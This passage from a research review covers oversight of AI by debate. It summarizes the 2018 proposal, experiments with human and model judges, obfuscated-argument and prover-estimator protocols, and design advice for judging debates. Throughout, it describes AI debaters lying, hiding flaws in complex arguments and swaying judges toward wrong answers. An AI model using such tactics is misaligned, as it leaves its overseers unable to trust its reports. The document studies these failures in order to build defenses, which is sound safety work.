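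D and E would also have to behave like TIDE's observers, who could read all the testimony and answer "unknown". If their prompt requires a yes or no answer, they will guess instead of expressing caution. The experiment supports keeping uninformed agents as reviewers who may abstain, but it doesn't support counting their guesses.

### Uninformed individuals in animal groups

The best-known argument for uninformed members comes from biology. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin and colleagues (2011) used simulations and experiments with golden shiners, a small schooling fish. They trained a majority of the fish to swim towards one colored target and a minority to swim towards another, whose color the species naturally prefers. The minority could win because its preference was stronger, but adding untrained fish returned control to the majority. *Collective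 Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* also reports that members with no preference can strengthen majority rule.

A similar effect might help a group that talks until it agrees. Suppose C has misread the clause and argues so insistently that A and B are about to give in. If D and E side with whichever view more agents hold, they could help A and B hold out. But in a plain vote, A and B already outvote C, so the effect offers no advantage.

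The comparison is weaker in other respects. Neither target was the right answer for the fish, so the experiment tested which preference would win, not which belief was true. Majority rule helps the contract group only when most informed agents have read the clause correctly. It would do harm when a minority is right, and language model groups already tend to suppress correct minorities. The untrained fish also had not learned to prefer either target, whereas D and E may share a strong tendency to answer "no".

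Other studies have the same limits. Sontag, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Formation and Change are Enhanced by Neutrality*, find that neutral members can help groups reach a consensus and change it later. Language models often agree too soon, so they may need more help changing a consensus than reaching one. Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, mixed cockroaches that preferred a scented shelter with others that had no preference. The mix didn't affect how robust the consensus was, but groups with fewer cockroaches that preferred the scented shelter chose it less often. In *Best-of-n decision making by human groups*, groups with an informed minority succeeded more often and agreed faster than groups with no informed members. This supports adding informed members but doesn't show that the uninformed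 ones helped.

A designer who wants to keep D and E can test their value by adding another set-up to the acceptance test, in which D and E read the discussion and ask questions but cannot vote or state an answer. If the group does no better than A, B and C do alone at the same cost, there is little reason to keep D and E.

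## What the findings mean for oversight by debate

A participation rule can stop D and E from deciding the answer. Oversight by debate instead gives the whole decision to the least informed party, a judge who has never seen the contract. The judge hears A argue that the customer has the right to leave and B argue against it. The judge doesn't need its own evidence, but it must be able to tell which arguments are grounded in the contract.

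### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, designed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. The game has five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
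5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Over many games, the agents should learn whatever wins. After training, a user can take an opening answer and skip the debate.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, agents do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues treat it as something to test for each kind of question and each kind of judge.

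"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess the point on which the argument ends, rather than compare every feature of the two places.

The format could help with a contract claim that is hard to support by quotation, such as "no clause forbids termination". B can refute it by quoting one clause that does. If B has the whole contract, wants to win and still quotes no such clause, that is some evidence that none exists.

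Irving and colleagues also argue mathematically that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems with exponentially many cases to check. The judge only needs to do calculations whose length grows moderately with the size of the question (polynomial time). For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are in a range and in each half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and so on. If the range has about a million numbers, the judge has only one number to check after 20 divisions.

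Debate also needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. If nobody reveals a coin, no debate can establish whether it landed heads. Irving and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier as the judge. It recognized 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels between them, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. The comparison favors debate somewhat, because the judge had to choose between only two digits in the debate, instead of ten, but the liar won if any of the nine false digits worked.

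### What carries over from cooperative groups

Empty votes and premature consensus are less of a problem in debate, because debaters don't vote and gain nothing by giving in. They can still be drawn towards agreement, though. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers assigned the sides in those tests, as in most debate experiments, whereas agents choose their own answers in the original proposal for debate.

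Assigning debaters to sides causes problems if one of them is uninformed. If D has to defend the right answer against B, B can quote real clauses selectively, while D has nothing to quote. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the most common cause of human judges' mistakes was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. So both debaters probably need the pages, even though the judge doesn't have them.

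The risk of deference also applies to the judge. Like an agent reading another agent's message, a judge reading a confident statement has to guess what the statement is based on. Judges on a panel can also copy one another, and judges that run on the same model tend to make the same errors.

### What an opponent adds

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone and then hears one advocate, who is right half the time whatever the judge thinks. The judge keeps every right answer that the advocate confirms. Its receptivity is 70%, so it corrects 70% of its wrong answers when the advocate argues for the right one. With resistance $r$, its accuracy is

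$$0.6\,(0.5 + 0.5\,r) + 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.44 + 0.3\,r$$

This gives 68% if resistance is 80%, but 57.5% if resistance is 45%. The advocate helps only if resistance is above about 53%.

Even with perfect resistance and receptivity, this judge would be right only 80% of the time, because on the other 20% of questions the judge and the advocate share the wrong answer and nobody argues for the right one. Adding an opposing debater ensures that someone argues for the right answer on those questions, but it also means the judge hears an argument against its view every time that view is right. Accuracy becomes $0.6\,r + 0.4\,c$, where $c$ is receptivity.

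| Judge's resistance | Alone | One advocate | Two opposing debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 76% |
| 45% | 60% | 57.5% | 55% |

If resistance and receptivity stay the same, adding an opponent only doubles the single advocate's effect on accuracy, whether that effect is a gain or a loss. The hope is that rebuttal improves the rates themselves. When B attacks the judge's correct view by quoting half a sentence from the contract, A can quote the other half. If such replies raised resistance from 45% to 80%, debate would give 76% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for one advocate.

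Experiments with a single adviser show how much error an opponent in a debate would have to correct. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied on an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

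Arguing for the truth gave the models an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own answer. Judges in real oversight would often have no feedback either, since debate is meant to settle questions they can't check. The results suggest that truth has little natural advantage when only one side speaks, but they don't refute the central assumption of debate, because these conversations had no opponent.

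### When only the debaters have the evidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate didn't make judges more accurate in a 2022 test on reading questions, but did in a 2023 test on the same questions. The 2023 researchers attributed the improvement to longer debates, the judges' chance to ask questions, and a larger gap in knowledge between debaters and judges, who couldn't read the story at all.

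Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, arguing for opposite answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The judges never saw the stories, but software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

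Human judges started at 60% accuracy, like the judge in the example, and debate raised them above 80%, the most that judge could reach with one advocate. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between the model judge's starting accuracy and that figure.

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive single advocates made it less accurate. This supports the central assumption behind debate, at least when the text is hidden and quotations are verified. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Letting the judge ask questions didn't improve human accuracy, which casts doubt on one explanation for the 2023 result.

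*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat a single advocate on every task, but the advocate had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made it easy to beat. When only the debaters had the article, debate also beat the judge's unaided answer, but it didn't beat a judge who could read the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in the mathematics and logic tasks, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none.

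Kenton and colleagues also let the advocate choose its answer. Judges believed a single advocate just as readily whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were slightly less accurate when the advocate's answer was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

These older results suggest that debate helps an uninformed judge mainly by bringing it evidence. If the judge can read the contract, giving it the contract is probably better than holding a debate.

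### When the judge can see everything but is weaker

A judge with all the evidence may still lack the skill to use it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and the 120 abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment of the solution.

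The gain in the table is the change in macro-F1, which here gives the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" equal weight. The last two columns show how often, in a reviewed set of correct verdicts, the judge did its own checking instead of summarizing what the speakers had said.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
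| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, judges improved mainly by approving fewer wrong solutions. Their false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while their false rejection rate stayed about the same. This matters for training because a model rewarded for wrong solutions learns to produce more of them.

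Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge treats the critic's statement as a claim to check. In the successful pairings, judges scored within three points of the critic, so they gained roughly what the critic knew. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge also checked less once a critic had spoken. A critic with no advantage resembles D, whose messages take up attention without adding evidence.

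Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would prevent a gain. It also covered only five pairings, and the successful ones involved more capable models. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In the programming tests, a second proposer arguing for its own solution wasn't an adequate substitute for the critic. These results concern the accuracy of verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training debaters.

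### When the judge already has a view

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the researchers recorded each judge's answer before the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with an incorrect one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, with three turns each.

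Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one advocate moved it from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Accuracy before debate was below 50% because many people held a false belief that favored the false statement. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, and at that size 57.6% is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The study is therefore better evidence that debate corrects some mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

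Model judges gave mixed results. Without an induced belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Many of the models probably knew the facts already, so debate could add little.

The researchers also used prompts to give Claude Sonnet 4 a correct or incorrect belief. The table shows its accuracy before and after.

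| Induced belief | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| Incorrect | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

If both groups of judges follow the formula for one advocate, these figures imply resistance of about 61% and receptivity of about 27%. The opponent protected correct beliefs but seems to have protected incorrect ones too. Instructing agents to resist their peers has a similar drawback. The result may not apply to other judges, since Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and judges with an incorrect belief also improved somewhat. The prompt also included instructions to keep to a perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so some of the change may reflect how each model balanced the two.

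Judges who discussed the debate afterwards tended to follow the majority. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. When the panel had to reach consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without the consensus requirement, a minority judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time.

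Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different judges, but not in panels of seven copies of the same judge. The different judges varied in both model and assigned personality, so it isn't clear which helped.

Combining people's separate votes worked better than having them discuss the debate in groups. Majority voting was 62.5% accurate after the debate, up from 43.1% before it, and voting weighted by confidence was 65.3% accurate, up from 45.8%. In a separate condition, accuracy was 63.0% before group discussion and 62.2% after it.

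### Debaters' beliefs and the last word

The central assumption of oversight by debate is about lying, but a debater can also defend a wrong answer sincerely. C would do this if it misread the termination clause, and it might then argue as well as an honest opponent with the right answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a debater's beliefs affect how persuasive it is. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same moral and opinion questions repeatedly and in different words, and kept 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed.

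This fits the idea that lying is harder, but it could also have happened because the judge shared the debaters' views. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing, so its own leaning probably mattered a good deal. The questions also had no right answers, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about accuracy.

GPT-5-chat, a separate model, compared single arguments and usually rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A judge that rewards these qualities could therefore favor a debater arguing against its own beliefs. When the prompt described a judge who would disagree with a debater's belief, the debater also often chose to defend the judge's view.

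When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. It could answer the first speaker's latest argument, and its own last argument went unanswered. Having the debaters speak simultaneously removes this advantage. In the cooperative groups that Xu and colleagues studied, the first speaker had more influence, but the speakers in those groups were also the voters.

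### Arguments too complex to check

Even an honest and capable debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take any computer too long to be practical. He will probably challenge a range that doesn't contain one, and Alice can then divide that range again. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

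Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, addressed a related weakness in the 2018 theory, which assumed that an honest debater could perform exponentially many steps. In their protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, so the protocols lose the main attraction of debate, which is that people need to follow only a single line of argument.

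Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single line and change the opponent's job. Bob no longer has to find the mistake:

1. Alice, the prover, states an answer and divides it into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
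4. Alice divides that subclaim, Bob estimates the new parts, and the process repeats.
5. At the last step, a person judges a claim small enough to check.

When Alice correctly says which way Bob is wrong, she scores points in proportion to the size of his error. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. The protocol tests Bob's earlier estimate against his new ones in the middle rounds and against the person's judgment in the last round.

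For example, suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. If Bob had to name the false one, he would fail 90% of the time. Here he instead gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain from hiding the mistake is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

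The difficulty is that Bob can also defeat a true argument by doubting every part of it a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to undo the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. If the customer's right to leave depended on 20 separate conditions, a single failure would be enough to undo it, and $\rho$ would be 20.

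An honest prover with a stable argument has an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of division. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug claim but 1/160,000 for the contract claim. Training on the contract claim would therefore need far more debates to detect the reward. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the estimator's protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability.

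Their results are theoretical, and they report no experiments with language models. They corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently. The guarantees concern average rewards over many questions and don't ensure a correct verdict in each debate. If people consistently make the same mistake when judging the final claims, the protocol will reward it.

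A reviewer without an opposing debater can sometimes check parts of an argument at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove limits on how often such a reviewer accepts a false claim. If a claim depends on 20 conditions, one of which is false, and the reviewer picks one at random each time, the claim passes 45 perfect checks about 10% of the time. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects a true condition in 1% of checks, a true claim passes all 45 only 64% of the time. With more checks, the reviewer therefore also rejects more true claims. The theory assumes that someone knows these error rates, and the researchers haven't tested it with people.

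### Designing a debate

If the contract is too confidential for the judge to read and A and B have to debate it, verified quotations are the safeguard with the best experimental support. In Khan and colleagues' tests with a model judge, accuracy fell when debaters could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, which suggests that free argument helps the wrong side more. Model judges sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. One inference is that the software should probably delete unverified quotations. An opponent might also catch omissions that automatic checks miss, because B can quote an exception that A left out.

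A designer can infer from Elasky and colleagues' results that one independent critique is worth trying before a longer debate. Before that, it is worth checking whether the critic recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does. The judge could see the evidence in these tests, so a judge who can't see the contract may need more than one exchange. If the debate continues, having the debaters take turns simultaneously avoids the advantage that speaking second gave in the tests.

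The judge should record an answer before the debate. Researchers have used this to measure what debate changes, but the experiments described here don't test whether recording an answer improves the verdict. It could also make judges stick to their first view. The benefit for an auditor is clearer, because the auditor can use the recorded answers to measure the judge's resistance and receptivity, as in cooperative groups, with a parallel run without the debate as the control.

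If there are several judges, they should vote before reading one another's verdicts. The human experiments support this, since voting did well and discussion added nothing. For model judges, the evidence against forced consensus is stronger than that for larger panels, as going from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues gained about four points by taking the majority of several verdicts from one model in debate, but not with a single advocate. Using judges from different model families is a reasonable precaution against shared errors, although the panel experiments tested varied judges only in discussion, not in independent voting.

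Judges should also be able to abstain. When Khan and colleagues set aside human verdicts with confidence below 75%, the remaining 65% of verdicts were right 94% of the time. In the 2026 experiments with people, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Model judges are often overconfident, so the threshold may work less well for them. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes over 98% confident in both orders even though swapping the two answers reversed its verdict. A designer could run each debate in both orders and refer it to a person if the verdict changes, but this rule is inferred from the bias and has not been tested.

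Letting debaters abstain has the least direct evidence. Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. The opponent may try to show that the question can be answered. If debaters didn't have to justify their ignorance, they could avoid losing by claiming that nothing is certain. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so the critic doesn't have to defend a false position, but this still requires a verdict. In the contract debate, a debater whose record contains no relevant page should be able to say so, and the software could then supply the page or send the question to a person.
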